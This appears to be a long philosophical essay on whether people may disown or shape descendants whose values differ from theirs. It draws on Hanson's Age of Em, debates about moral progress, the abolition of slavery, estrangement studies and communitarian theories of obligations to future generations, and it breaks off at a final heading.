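# Descendants whose values differ from ours: disowning them, shaping them, and the risk of value lock-in

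## What it means to disown descendants over their values

Most people care to some degree about those who will come after them. Parents save for their children, and governments pay for forests, sea walls and nuclear-waste stores that will mostly benefit people not yet born. Those later people will probably hold moral views that many of their ancestors would have found wrong, because values have already changed a great deal. Ian Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) starts from the observation that most people today approve of democracy and gender equality and disapprove of violence and wealth inequality, while most people in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century thought otherwise. If values keep changing, does that give people today a reason to stop caring about their descendants, or even to prevent them from holding different values?

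In this debate, descendants are whoever we produce by birth or upbringing. Some writers, including the economist Robin Hanson, also count the artificial minds that humans design. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson argued that common fears about the values of AI systems apply to any descendants who change. To disown descendants is to withdraw concern or support from them, or to act to prevent their way of life, because of the values they hold. Hanson borrowed the word "disown" from family life in a short, undated essay, *On Disowning Descendants*.

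### Hanson's argument

Hanson starts with parents who disown a child for betraying a value they hold dear. He does not think they are confused, because anyone whose values a child could deeply betray has reason to watch for betrayal and respond strongly to it. But before they act, he thinks they should ask whether the value is something they care about fundamentally, or an opinion they adopted because it seemed to support something they care about more. Parents whose child refuses to fight in a war for the nation should ask this about patriotism, and parents whose child goes to work for a cigarette manufacturer should ask it about their opposition to smoking. They would also be wise to study the child's life and views in some detail.

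Hanson then moves from one child to a whole era. Foragers who lived beside farmers often condemned the farmers' way of life, and farmers often condemned industrial life. Many must have felt tempted to disown any descendants who took up the despised new ways. Disowning them might have kept these foragers and farmers true to their core values, but we would have advised them to look carefully at those descendants first. The next era may differ from ours as much as ours differs from the farmers', so people who recoil from a forecast of it and want to fight to prevent it should take the same advice. They should try to see that era as its typical residents would, find out what those residents enjoy and take pride in, and listen to their criticisms of us. To anyone who has done all this and still wants to disown them, Hanson writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

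Hanson argues from consistency. Many foragers and farmers would have disowned modern readers as descendants. Those readers would have wanted a hearing, so they should give their own descendants one. The argument establishes no more than that, and Hanson doesn't claim it does.

The idea of disowning descendants over their values depends on the notion of a *core value*, which is something a person cares about for its own sake. A *derived opinion* is one she holds because it seems to serve something else. One way to tell them apart is to suppose that the further goal is fully met by other means and ask whether anything is still missing. Take a father who opposes the cigarette trade because smoking kills. If his daughter's employer made cigarettes harmless, he would have no complaint left, so his opposition is a derived opinion that rests on his concern for health. Another father might still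 object because he finds it shameful to sell people a craving, and that objection reflects a core value. The test is far from reliable, since an opinion someone has held for forty years can feel like a core value, and a parent in the middle of a quarrel is a poor judge of the difference.

Passing the test shows integrity, because the person stays true to their core values, but those values may still be bad. A slaveholder who believed in racial hierarchy for its own sake would have been true to his core values in disowning an abolitionist son. So when Hanson allows that rejecting a strange future may keep people true to their core values, he is not saying that they would be right to reject it.

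### Does a closer look settle it?

Hanson put a nearly identical passage into his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed at length in *Book Review* (2016). In the book, Hanson forecasts a society of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains. Employers can copy an em as often as they like, so wages fall to the bare cost of running one. Most ems work very long hours, and some copies exist only for a single task and are then deleted. Readers are likely to be horrified at first, but the society seems better on the second look that Hanson recommends. Nobody goes hungry, petty crime has almost vanished, work is plentiful, and the ems live in virtual surroundings without dirt or cockroaches. Most of them are copies of people who already liked hard work.

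Alexander took that second look and still disliked what he saw. In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson noted that Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's claims about what would happen if cheap ems arrived. Alexander objects that *Brave New World* also has ample food, little crime and full employment, and that people care about more than material security. He concedes that a utilitarian would find it hard to argue with a world where everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day, but points out that they are happy because somebody selected for people who feel that way.

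That is a problem for Hanson's advice to take up the residents' point of view. If some process selects or shapes people to enjoy their lives, any study of them will find enjoyment, whatever else they have lost. The same problem applies to us. People who grew up in industrial societies like them partly because they grew up there, and a forager could fairly point that out. The residents' contentment is therefore some evidence that their lives are good, but weaker evidence than Hanson's advice suggests.

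A parent can also visit the child, argue with her and find out that he has misjudged her, which nobody can do with the people in Hanson's age of em. Those people may well never exist. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and for at least 10% without that condition. That seems a good reason to be slower to disown them than a parent would be, but it isn't a reason to ignore the forecast, since people take precautions against dangers much less likely than one in ten.

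Alexander also criticizes an attitude that Hanson does not hold but that many of his readers might. People with this attitude reason that their traditionalist ancestors would have hated racial equality and secularism, and were wrong, so they approve in advance of whatever their descendants come to believe. Alexander recalls a science-fiction story about an otherwise ordinary spacefaring future in which rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. Alexander thinks people can keep approving in advance because they consider only future values slightly more progressive than their own, and shout down anyone who proposes worse. To ask seriously about descendants whose values differ from ours, we have to picture values that offend us. Alexander credits Hanson with doing so, but is less sure about Hanson's calm. He asks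 whether a person could admit that her values are provincial and arbitrary and still defend them at any cost.

### Great-grandchildren without family ties

A hypothetical generation that values family loyalty is a milder case than simulated workers, and easier to think about. Its members nurse their aged parents at home, take a brother's side in a dispute, cross the country for a cousin's wedding and think less of anyone who would not. They have good reason to expect that their great-grandchildren will live well and be healthy, honest and kind to their neighbours, with many friends. But the great-grandchildren will think family ties unimportant. They will see a sister as one acquaintance among many, few of them will know a great-grandparent's name, and they won't feel that anything is missing.

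The first step is Hanson's check of whether the older generation values loyalty for its own sake. Perhaps they prize it because, for most of history, relatives were the only nurses and the only insurance anyone had. In that case, great-grandchildren with good hospitals and reliable pensions already have what loyalty was meant to provide, and the older generation has lost nothing it cared about. But if loyalty still matters to them for its own sake after they have thought this through, that same loyalty seems to forbid disowning their family. A woman who cuts off her great-grandchildren for their indifference to kin is treating kin much as they do. Whether she contradicts herself depends on whether she thinks loyalty binds people even to relatives who will never return it.

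### What disowning them would consist of

In ordinary families, disowning a child means withdrawing money and affection. In *The Freedom to Disown* (Econlib, 2012), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that almost everyone thinks it wrong to disown an adult child lightly, but almost everyone also thinks parents have a right to do it. He explains that the child has no just claim to the parent's esteem or riches. Several readers replied that the law in France, Italy and elsewhere guarantees children part of an estate, so the intuition about money is less universal than he supposes. Caplan's example comes from the television series *Downton Abbey*, in which Sybil, an aristocrat's daughter, decides to marry the family's chauffeur. Her father keeps telling her that he won't allow it. He can withdraw his money and approval, but he has no legal power to stop the wedding.

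Disowning a whole future can mean three different things. People might *care less* about those who will live in it, so that news of their great-grandchildren's happiness would please them less than it once would have. They might *refuse to sacrifice* for those descendants, by spending what they would otherwise have saved or by leaving a costly environmental problem alone. Or they might act to *prevent* that future, either by causing other people to exist instead or by making sure the great-grandchildren grow up with different values.

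Hanson's essay shifts from withdrawing support to preventing an outcome. The parents in it withdraw something of their own, while the people who recoil from a strange future fight to stop it, which is much closer to forbidding Sybil's wedding than to cutting off her allowance. Anyone who wants to justify that fight therefore needs a further argument, even if parents who disown their children can be completely defended.

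The same holds for the other combinations. Caring less about someone does not cancel what we owe them. People care less about strangers than about friends, but they still may not poison a stranger's well. If the loyalists have a duty to leave behind a liveable climate simply because their great-grandchildren could suffer, then caring less about those great-grandchildren does not weaken the duty.

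People can also refuse to sacrifice for their descendants without caring any less about them. The great-grandchildren may be richer, the loyalists' own children may need the money more, or the reason may be that the great-grandchildren are more distant relatives. Andreas Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022) considers the view that a society may give less weight to later generations because family relatedness declines from one generation to the next. If that view is right, the loyalists need to give up less for their great-grandchildren, and the reduction is the same whether or not the great-grandchildren share their values. The argument is about kinship, so it doesn't justify giving less to descendants because their values are strange. Mogensen also asks whether such discounting is obligatory or merely permissible. If it is only permissible, a generation that chose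 to give more would do nothing wrong.

People who try to prevent their descendants from holding different values often do so because they care a great deal about them. Parents plead with a son about his drug habit because they love him, and a loyalist who believes that people without family ties miss one of the best things in life will want to change her great-grandchildren's minds for their own sake. But she needs some right to decide what other people will value, which someone who merely withholds affection or money does not need. She might claim to know better. By 2005, Hanson had raised this dispute over how far to constrain descendants to be like us, and he attributed part of it to "moral arrogance". The blogger Peter (2005), in *Truth and Human Nature*, partly agreed, and explained the phrase as at least one group overestimating its ability to know what is best. That group could as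 easily be the descendants as the ancestors.

### Welfare, kinship and time

The disagreement over the loyalists' great-grandchildren is partly about which kind of reason counts. *Impersonal welfare* is how well lives go, counted equally whoever leads them. By that measure the loyalists have no complaint, because their great-grandchildren live well. Hanson appeals to the same measure when he reminds people who would rather keep the industrial era that the next era might contain far more creatures who find their lives worth living, and might be better able to prevent the extinction of civilization. An *agent-relative reason*, by contrast, depends on one's own relation to a person. A mother, for example, has a reason to pull her own daughter out of the river first that a bystander does not have. Such reasons usually favour our own descendants over other people's. They may also weaken with each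 generation, as in the view Mogensen examines.

A person's *values on reflection* are what she would value after learning the relevant facts and thinking well about them. *Value drift* is change over time that earlier holders would not endorse even after such reflection, so a change can shock people without being drift. If the loyalists, once they understood their great-grandchildren's lives, would come to agree that friendship does everything kinship ever did, then the great-grandchildren have only adopted that view first. If the loyalists would still object, the change is drift, and it is a loss by the values they would hold on reflection. Nobody can observe her own values on reflection, however, so the loyalists will have to guess which case they are facing. Hanson's advice supplies some of the facts they need, about how the descendants live and what they think of us, but the loyalists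 would still have to think those facts through.

It also matters whether the change can be undone. If the great-grandchildren's indifference to family is a passing fashion, their own grandchildren may revive the old ties. *Value lock-in* would prevent that. EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future of life originating on Earth, as might happen under a permanent dictatorship. Lock-in would make the loyalists' loss permanent, and so would give them a stronger reason to act early. But if they managed to fix family loyalty in place for good, they would impose on later generations the same kind of lock-in they feared.

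The loyalists have two questions to answer, and answering one doesn't answer the other. The first is what they owe to great-grandchildren who will never think of them as family. The second is whether they may stop their descendants from becoming such people.

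## How values change from one generation to the next

The loyalists' great-grandchildren might care little about family ties because their parents failed to pass the value on, because pensions and hospitals had made relatives less necessary, or because somebody had convinced them that friends deserve everything family used to get. The loyalists have reason to care about the cause, because on reflection they are more likely to accept a change produced by good arguments than one produced by rising wages.

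### Five ways a society's values change

Children take values from their parents, but also from friends, teachers and what they see around them, so they copy their parents imperfectly. Imperfect copying alone needn't change a society's average loyalty, for example, since some children turn out more loyal than their parents and others less. But it makes an unusual family more ordinary over time. Suppose, for illustration, that children keep half of the gap between their parents' loyalty and the society's average. Grandchildren then keep a quarter of it and great-grandchildren an eighth, so an exceptionally loyal family should expect fairly ordinary great-grandchildren even if the average never changes.

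A society's opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because the old die and the young who replace them think differently. Suppose 70% of the oldest adults and 30% of the youngest believe that children must care for their elderly parents, and that each year one adult in fifty dies and a young one takes their place. Support then falls by 0.8 percentage points a year, or 8 points in a decade. If surveys found a fall of 20 points over that decade, many people must have changed their minds as well. Replacement explains how a difference between young and old spreads, but not why the young differ in the first place.

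Cultures compete as whole groups, and the winners' values become more common even if nobody finds them convincing. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, describes several forms of this competition in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias. One culture can conquer another, attract its people as immigrants, cope better with a new environment or have more children. MacAskill adds that higher fertility or faster growth doesn't make a society morally superior.

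Economic conditions may change people's values more directly. Hanson thinks that fear of hunger and disaster helped turn foragers into hard-working, self-controlled farmers, and that wealth removes this fear. In his view, people in rich industrial societies are drifting back towards forager habits, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less religion, war and work.

Values also change through argument. In *A Better Ape* (2022), the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell emphasize what they call *consistency reasoning*. A person notices that she judges two cases differently although she can see no morally relevant difference between them, and she revises whichever judgement seems harder to defend. For example, someone who thinks it cruel to beat a dog might change her mind about how pigs are treated. Better factual beliefs help, because she has to know how pigs live before she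 can notice the inconsistency.

### Rising wealth or moral learning?

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks people have slowly been learning moral truths. Over several centuries, attitudes to slavery, torture, women's suffrage, colonization and much else have moved in the same liberal direction in nearly every country. He argues that we should expect this if there are objective moral truths and people have some access to them.

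In *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that if moral beliefs changed because people were learning, they should change fastest when people get the most new information. People should also learn a great deal from one another, so he argues that learning can't explain why countries differ so much at any one time. His most interesting objection is that a rational learner's opinions shouldn't follow a steady trend. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident ought to be more confident already, so her opinion should move up or down unpredictably, whereas attitudes to slavery and women's suffrage have mostly moved one way.

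He prefers to explain the trend by wealth. Researchers who compare national values find two main factors, one of which correlates strongly with average national income. That factor also rises as a country grows richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in the factor. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, makes the same point with clothes. Ornate dress used to signal wealth, but stopped doing so once the middle class could afford it. Plain dress then spread widely without being objectively correct, and morality may have spread in the same way.

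The argument from steady trends is weaker than it looks, because people in a society don't all learn at the same time. If a good argument reaches another 1% of the population each year, support for its conclusion will rise steadily for decades, even though each convert changed her mind only once. The correlation with wealth is also consistent with arguments changing people's values. Hanson notes that richer people within a country don't hold these values more than their poorer neighbours do, so the cause must act on the society as a whole. That could be security, as he thinks, but it could also be schools and newspapers, where people encounter arguments. Wealth might explain the whole change, as Hanson suggests, but the correlation can't establish that.

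### How much does argument do?

Hanson has also doubted that expert deliberation has done much to change values. MacAskill calls reason, reflection and empathy the most important mechanisms for *improving* moral views. Both could be right if most changes in values have other causes but most improvements come from reasoning.

*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) found very thin evidence that moral reasoning causes moral progress. Kumar and Campbell rely on experiments with trolley problems, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. In a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, participants judged some cases in which the agent pushes a person to his death and others in which he diverts the danger. Reading a pushing case first shifted ratings of the diverting case by an average of half a point on a seven-point scale. Kumar and Campbell take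 this as a sign that people were trying to be consistent.

Other psychologists explain the effect differently, and a half-point shift is much smaller than the change involved in deciding that slavery is wrong. Rehren and Blunden also cite a systematic review of experiments that encouraged people to reflect or made reflection harder, most of which found no significant effect on moral judgement. Small shifts might add up if people reasoned often and the shifts lasted, but Rehren and Blunden knew of no study that had followed people over time to test this.

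Historical evidence is also hard to interpret. Suppose that during some period more people learned how slaves lived and more people came to oppose slavery. To credit reasoning for the change, we would need to know that the same people did both, and that they learned the facts first. We would also have to rule out common causes. For instance, an improving economy might leave people with less to worry about, making them both more curious about strangers and more generous to them.

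None of this supports Hanson's view that reflection did little. Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea how much it did, and Hanson's correlations between countries raise the same worry about common causes. Rehren and Blunden also consider reasoning only as a *direct* cause, where many individuals reason their way to a new belief. An argument might instead convince a few people, whose prestige or laws then lead everyone else to adopt the belief. Some arguments don't reach even a few people. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* gives the example of Jeremy Bentham, who wrote essays against criminalizing sodomy but never published them in his lifetime because he feared ridicule.

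### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson has recently added the more pessimistic claim that shared values are now changing in ways that harm the societies that hold them. He presented it in a 2024 talk, which *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes, and at more length in *Our Big Oops* on Overcoming Bias.

Hanson argues that humans succeeded because they copied each other's behaviour and groups whose customs worked badly died out. That process needs many different cultures, strong selection among them, and customs and surroundings that change slowly enough for selection to keep up. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly destroyed some of them. If one culture adopted a ruinous custom, its neighbours soon took its place. Since then, they have merged into a few hundred national cultures and, he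 thinks, into one world culture led by elites. Cultures now hardly ever die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and we treat the activists who change norms fastest as heroes.

The problem concerns norms that people can't easily vary by themselves, such as how many children a respectable couple has or how long the young stay in school. With little selection, these norms can drift in any direction, and Hanson thinks most places they could end up are worse than where they started. Technology and business don't have this problem, because a firm can try a new method on its own and fail without ruining everyone else.

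Hanson's *cultural drift* concerns whether a norm helps the culture that holds it survive, whereas value drift, as defined earlier, depends on whether people who held the earlier values would endorse the change on reflection. A society could come to prefer small families for reasons its ancestors would accept, and Hanson might still count the change as maladaptive. His reply to people who don't care about adaptiveness is that lineages that fail to adapt disappear, and can then achieve nothing else. That is a good reason to want one's values to survive, but it doesn't follow that the values that survive are good.

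His best evidence is low fertility. He finds it plausible that drift also explains the rise in mental illness, excessive regulation and overspending on medicine, but each has many other possible causes. He expects small, insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, to dominate the world in a few centuries. Ten doublings in two hundred years would multiply a group about a thousandfold, but only if its birth rate held and most of its children stayed in the group for that whole period. If he is right, the people of that future may care much more about family than the loyalists do.

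On Hanson's account, reasoning mattered a great deal to how modern values began to change, mostly by making people willing to give up the values they had inherited. In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, on Overcoming Bias, he polled people on sixteen possible causes of the change and scored each out of 100. The decline of religious belief got 100, confidence in rational analysis 85, and the sense that old norms no longer helped societies win 82. He distinguishes causes that loosen old values from causes that point towards particular new ones, and notes that the loosening causes scored 2.8 times as much in total. But he listed ten of those and only six of the others, so the ratio per cause is about 1.7. He would also have preferred to poll historians. He thinks people saw rapid progress in technology, credited it to reason, and wrongly trusted reason to redesign their norms as well.

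### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill uses the British abolition of slavery to test whether such changes are inevitable. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market thinking was on the rise. MacAskill follows the historian Seymour Drescher, who disputed this decline in *Econocide* (1977). British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined before abolition, and the price of sugar in British shops rose by about half afterwards. The government paid slave owners £20 million, 40% of the Treasury's annual spending, and the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain almost 2% of its national income each year from 1807 to 1867. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, agrees that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about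 falling profits, but notes that Williams's point about free-market ideology has held up better.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that Britain abolished slavery because it was no longer profitable. They are much weaker evidence against Hanson's claim that rich societies acquire different values, because Britain was growing richer and a rich country can afford expensive moral commitments.

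MacAskill concludes that abolition may well have been *contingent*, meaning that history could have gone another way. He takes seriously the historian David Eltis's view that liberal thought made abolition very likely, but also the view in Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) that the movement was a historical accident. In its introduction to an interview with Brown, 80,000 Hours gives one argument for contingency, which is that many civilizations had slavery but only one ever produced a lasting campaign against it. The thousands of years without such a campaign are evidence for contingency, but the lack of a second one after 1807 is much weaker evidence, because Britain was by then pressing other countries to give up the slave trade and nobody can know what they would have done if left alone.

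Brown is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a conversation with the magazine Asterisk. He still denies that abolition was inevitable and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, but he says he isn't claiming that its end was unlikely or highly contingent. Wyman-McCarthy also points out that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, when the loss of the American colonies had made Britons unusually receptive to moral reform of their empire, while MacAskill stresses the activists' choices. If Brown is right, equally determined activists might have failed thirty years earlier.

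According to Brown, many people in eighteenth-century Britain already thought slavery was wrong. They were horrified when they heard about it and then carried on as before, much as many people today disapprove of how farms treat animals and still eat meat. The American Revolution made this private discomfort a political issue, because each side blamed the other for slavery. Quakers took up the cause partly to reaffirm their identity as Quakers, and Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, also wanted to make his name.

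Argument helped change attitudes to slavery. An old legal defence held that slaves were captives from a just war whose captors had spared their lives. In the mid-eighteenth century, people began to treat this as a convenient fiction. Brown says he is now less sceptical about the influence of such new ideas than when he wrote his book. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, doubts that abstract argument is enough, and credits the abolitionists with giving Britons compelling reasons to redefine British honour.

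Force also helped end slavery. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that MacAskill singles out the eccentric Quaker campaigner Benjamin Lay and never mentions Toussaint Louverture or Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the revolution of enslaved people in Haiti. People who free themselves by fighting don't have to convince their owners first. MacAskill does acknowledge enslaved rebels, and says that the Jamaican uprising of 1831–1832 helped persuade members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. Abroad, much of the pressure for abolition came from British diplomacy and the Royal Navy. It is hard to attribute the change to a single cause.

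### Old values in new circumstances

If Britons already disapproved of slavery, abolition looks more like people acting on an old value than adopting a new one. In *An Interpretation of Value Change*, Melnyk (2021) defends a related view of the climate change dispute, which many people describe as a clash between the values of the young and the old.

She traces that description to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, although he didn't write about value change. Berlin held that there are many real values, such as liberty and equality, that they often conflict, and that no common measure can settle which should take priority. If that is right, a generation that puts the environment above growth has made a different tragic choice from its parents. Ronald Dworkin held instead that real values support one another and that we understand each in light of the rest. When two seem to conflict, we have probably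 misunderstood at least one. Melnyk develops this into the view that people gradually extend the values they already have to new parts of life. Parents and children may both care about fairness, and the children now apply it to those who will suffer from a warmer climate.

This reduces the apparent disagreement because the dispute becomes one about how to apply core values. The loyalists might discover that they valued family loyalty because it meant standing by people who depend on them. If their great-grandchildren stand by their friends in the same way, they have kept the value and changed whom it covers.

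Melnyk argues, in part, that the idea of a clash is unproductive because it doesn't help resolve conflicts. That may be so, but some conflicts are real even if it would be more useful to see them otherwise. It is also too easy to find continuity if we describe the old value vaguely, since almost any two societies value "respect" in some sense. A better test is whether the people who held the old value, once they understood the new practice, would recognize it as serving what they cared about. For example, someone who thinks she owes her brother loyalty because he is her brother won't be satisfied to hear that her descendants are good to their friends.

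### Judging a change in advance

Hanson reminds people that they are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force later generations to be more Greek. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith answers that this proves little, since even people who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad that nobody had given them other values. He thinks the right question, at first pass, is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after reflection, that they had left us alone. Nobody can ask them, but Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be by our values. On one traditional view, we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he would come to agree.

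Hanson can't easily rely on that reassurance. If reasoning has little to do with how values change, we have no particular reason to expect that the Greeks would come to accept our values, or that we would come to accept our descendants'. Carlsmith points out that this makes the future more alarming by our own standards. It therefore gives people who care about the future a reason to want more control over it, which is the opposite of what Hanson recommends.

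A further difficulty in forecasting our descendants' values follows from Hanson's own point about rational learning. We can extrapolate from birth rates or incomes, but we can't foresee which new arguments will convince our great-grandchildren, because if we already knew those arguments and found them sound, we would accept them now. Our forecasts will therefore tend to describe what they believe without their best reasons for believing it, so their values will look more arbitrary to us than they may turn out to be.

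Someone who reads a forecast of her descendants may mistake a change in conduct for a change in values. Brown wouldn't be surprised if people a few decades from now conclude that today's meat eaters must have been moral infants who didn't realize that eating meat was cruel. In his view they would be wrong, because we do know it is cruel. A person today who read about these strict vegetarians and their contempt for what their ancestors ate might think their values alien, even though they were only acting on a belief she already held.

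## Whether concern for descendants depends on shared values

If the loyalists decide on reflection that their great-grandchildren's indifference to family is a loss, they would then have to ask whether they still owe anything to people who have lost that value. Some philosophers hold that people have duties only to those who share their idea of the good life, so a large enough change in values would end the duty to descendants. Others base that duty on unfinished projects, common institutions or descent alone. Researchers can't observe how people treat great-grandchildren who don't exist yet, but they have studied relationships between mothers and living children who reject their values.

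### Mothers and estranged children

In *Estrangement Between Mothers and Adult Children*, Megan Gilligan, Jill Suitor and Karl Pillemer (2015) asked why some children lose touch with their mothers while their siblings don't. They drew on interviews with 566 American mothers aged 65 to 75 who had at least two living adult children, and analyzed 2,013 mother-child pairs in 561 families. They counted a mother and child as estranged if the two had had no contact for a year, or if they had very little contact and the mother also called the relationship distant. By that definition, 64 mothers, about 11%, had at least one estranged child.

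The researchers compared two possible causes of estrangement between mothers and their children. One was that the child had broken society's norms, by committing crimes or abusing drink or drugs. The other was that the mother saw the child's values as different from her own. The researchers had expected norm-breaking to matter, since earlier research had found that it brings parents guilt and shame. Norm-breaking didn't predict estrangement, but a perceived difference in values strongly did.

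*Estrangement likely when adult child does not share mother's values, study finds* (2015), a release from Iowa State University, describes a devout 75-year-old Catholic who had much less contact with one son after he divorced and remarried. She said it pained her to judge him, but she had her religion and her morals. Both of her other children had drunk driving arrests and a history of substance abuse, but that didn't bother her. She called one of them, a son, her success story because he was married.

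The offences in the study were fairly mild. According to The Boston Globe's *Differing values can create clashes between mothers, adult children*, none of the children had been convicted of a serious violent crime, so the study can't show that mothers would overlook one. It also relied on the mothers to say how far their children's values differed from theirs. A woman who hasn't spoken to her son for years may come to feel that they never had much in common, in which case the estrangement caused the perceived difference. Gilligan adds that sometimes the child breaks off contact, pulling away from the mother's criticism.

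An outcome can also be rare even when it has a strong predictor. In The Conversation's *Why do some moms cut ties with their kids?*, Gilligan writes that fewer than 2% of the mothers were estranged from more than one child, so the estranged pairs must have been only 3% or 4% of the 2,013 pairs. Surely more than 4% of adult children disagree with their mothers about religion, marriage or work, so most families seem to live with such disagreements.

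Values played a smaller part in a later survey. Sarah Schoppe-Sullivan and Joshua Coleman analysed answers from 1,035 estranged mothers who belonged to an email discussion list about estrangement. According to *Study examines what makes adult children cut ties with parents* (2021), 79.1% of them thought that relatives had turned the child against them, and 62.4% thought that the child's mental health or addiction had played a role. Only 35.7% mentioned a disagreement over values, and very few of those meant religion or sexuality. In other research, adult children tend to blame emotional abuse, clashing expectations or personality. These results don't refute Gilligan's, because the survey didn't include children who were still on good terms with their mothers. It also relied on the beliefs of estranged mothers, who may not be the best judges of what went wrong. But it does weaken the claim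 that values are usually the reason for estrangement.

Neither study shows whether the Catholic mother was right. Her case resembles the one in Hanson's essay on disowning, since marriage, unlike sobriety, seems to have been a core value for her. But she and her son lost contact and support. Most people would think she still ought to take in his children if his house burned down, whatever she felt about his second wedding.

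Affection can cool after a divorce, so it is a shaky basis for duties to people whose values nobody can yet know. The philosopher John Rawls nonetheless relied on it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing which generation they belonged to, and then had to explain why they would save anything for the next one. According to Katrina Forrester's *The problem of the future in postwar Anglo-American political philosophy* (2016), he assumed that they represented family lines joined by "ties of sentiment between successive generations". Forrester notes that this limited their concern to two or three generations of descendants, so great-grandchildren would be at the edge of it.

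### A shared idea of the good life

Martin Golding tried to give the duty a stronger justification in "Obligations to Future Generations" (*The Monist*, 1972). He argued that we have an obligation to people when we can recognize what is good for them as a good that makes a claim on us, and that we can do so when they fall under our *social ideal*, our picture of a good human life. People united by such an ideal form a *moral community*, and future people belong to it if our ideal will still apply to how they live. The further away they are, the less likely that is and the less we can know about it, so our obligations to remote generations are weaker.

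Golding's critics quickly saw whom this view leaves out. Forrester cites Brian Barry's 1977 complaint that on such a view we owe something to future people only if we expect them to live in ways we would recognize as belonging to our own community. D. Clayton Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, found in it "an odd and undesirable form of relativism". He didn't pursue the objection, but an example shows its force. Suppose two generations could each bury the same poison, which would kill the same people in three hundred years. The first generation's idea of the good life covers those people, but the second's is too narrow to include them. If the duty depended on a generation's idea of the good life, only the first would do wrong by burying the poison, because the second's narrow-mindedness would have freed it of the duty.

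In *Why Posterity Matters* (1995), Avner de-Shalit derives some of our obligations to descendants from a community that extends into the future. He argues that we owe people of the near future *positive* duties, which include supplying them with goods, even some they could do without. These duties "fade away" as generations become more remote. We keep a strong *negative* duty to avoid causing anyone enormous harm or death, however far off they are, and to try to relieve any distress we can foresee. De-Shalit doesn't base this duty on community. He compares it to the feeling many Westerners have that they should help starving people in Somalia, with whom they share no communal life.

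In his theory, the positive duties fade with changes in values as well as with distance in time. A community needs what he calls *moral similarity*, common values and norms that give its members a basis for arguing with one another. As values change, each generation has fewer of them in common with its remote successors.

De-Shalit doesn't require members of a community to agree, however. He insists that they must always be free to question its values, try to change them, or leave. If the loyalists' great-grandchildren give up family loyalty after a long argument about what relatives deserve, they have used this freedom. They would also still share the loyalists' respect for honesty, kindness and friendship. On de-Shalit's view, the loyalists would almost certainly keep their positive duties to them, since the great-grandchildren are near in time and differ in one respect. Golding's view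 gives a less certain answer, which depends on whether the loyalists can imagine a good life without family ties.

The philosopher Norman Care accepts that communities create duties but denies that we can form one with future people, because we and they can't respond to each other. De-Shalit replies that people do feel connected across generations. Environmental writers express remorse for the burdens we are leaving behind, Christians baptize their children, universities hold matriculation ceremonies, and countries honour soldiers who died before most of the mourners were born.

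This is good evidence that people identify with the past, but weaker evidence that they share a community with the future, because a student at her matriculation knows something about the scholars who came before her and nothing about those who will come after. The ceremonies are also evidence against the view that moral similarity ties the community together. A medieval cleric who watched a modern matriculation would recognize the robes and perhaps the Latin, but be appalled by much of what the students believe. If he and the students belong to the same community, it is because they inherited an institution from him, regardless of whether they kept his values.

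Contemporaries with foreign values are a harder test. Suppose a family moves in next door to one of the loyalists from a society that thinks it shameful to favour relatives, and they still think so. The loyalist may find them cold, but she would be wrong to let their child go without schooling or to want the local hospital to treat them last. She has these positive duties even though her neighbours reject something she cares about deeply. De-Shalit can explain this by saying that neighbours form a community by living and dealing with one another. But distant generations have no such contact, so he has to rely on similarity to connect them, and he needs a reason why it should be a good substitute.

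Perhaps shared values affect only what we should leave to people, not whether we should leave them anything. The loyalists would waste their money if they endowed a fund to bring third cousins together for weddings that none of them wanted to attend, but the same cousins could use a well-built hospital. Golding's worry about remote generations is convincing when it concerns our ignorance of what would be good for them, but that ignorance is a reason to leave them things nearly anyone could use rather than to leave them nothing.

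De-Shalit also argues that positive duties fade because people shouldn't be morally required to do what they can't imagine. He thinks people will at least listen if asked to share coal with those who will live six or twelve generations from now, but will laugh if asked to share it with someone in the year 3993. They might, but few people would laugh at a request not to leave that person a leaking store of radioactive waste, which is no easier to imagine. De-Shalit accepts that a duty not to harm requires some positive policies. Somebody has to pay for the store and guard it, so even this minimal duty could be expensive.

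In an encyclopedia entry, *Future generations, obligations to* (1998), he called communitarianism perhaps the most plausible approach. He thought that utilitarianism may demand too much of people alive now, and that theories basing morality on agreement don't easily settle whose agreement counts. He argues that someone who already thinks she owes her fellow citizens something because they are hers should extend the thought to citizens not yet born. He doesn't try to prove that belonging to a community creates duties, so anyone who doubts this would need a different argument.

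### Projects that outlive their makers

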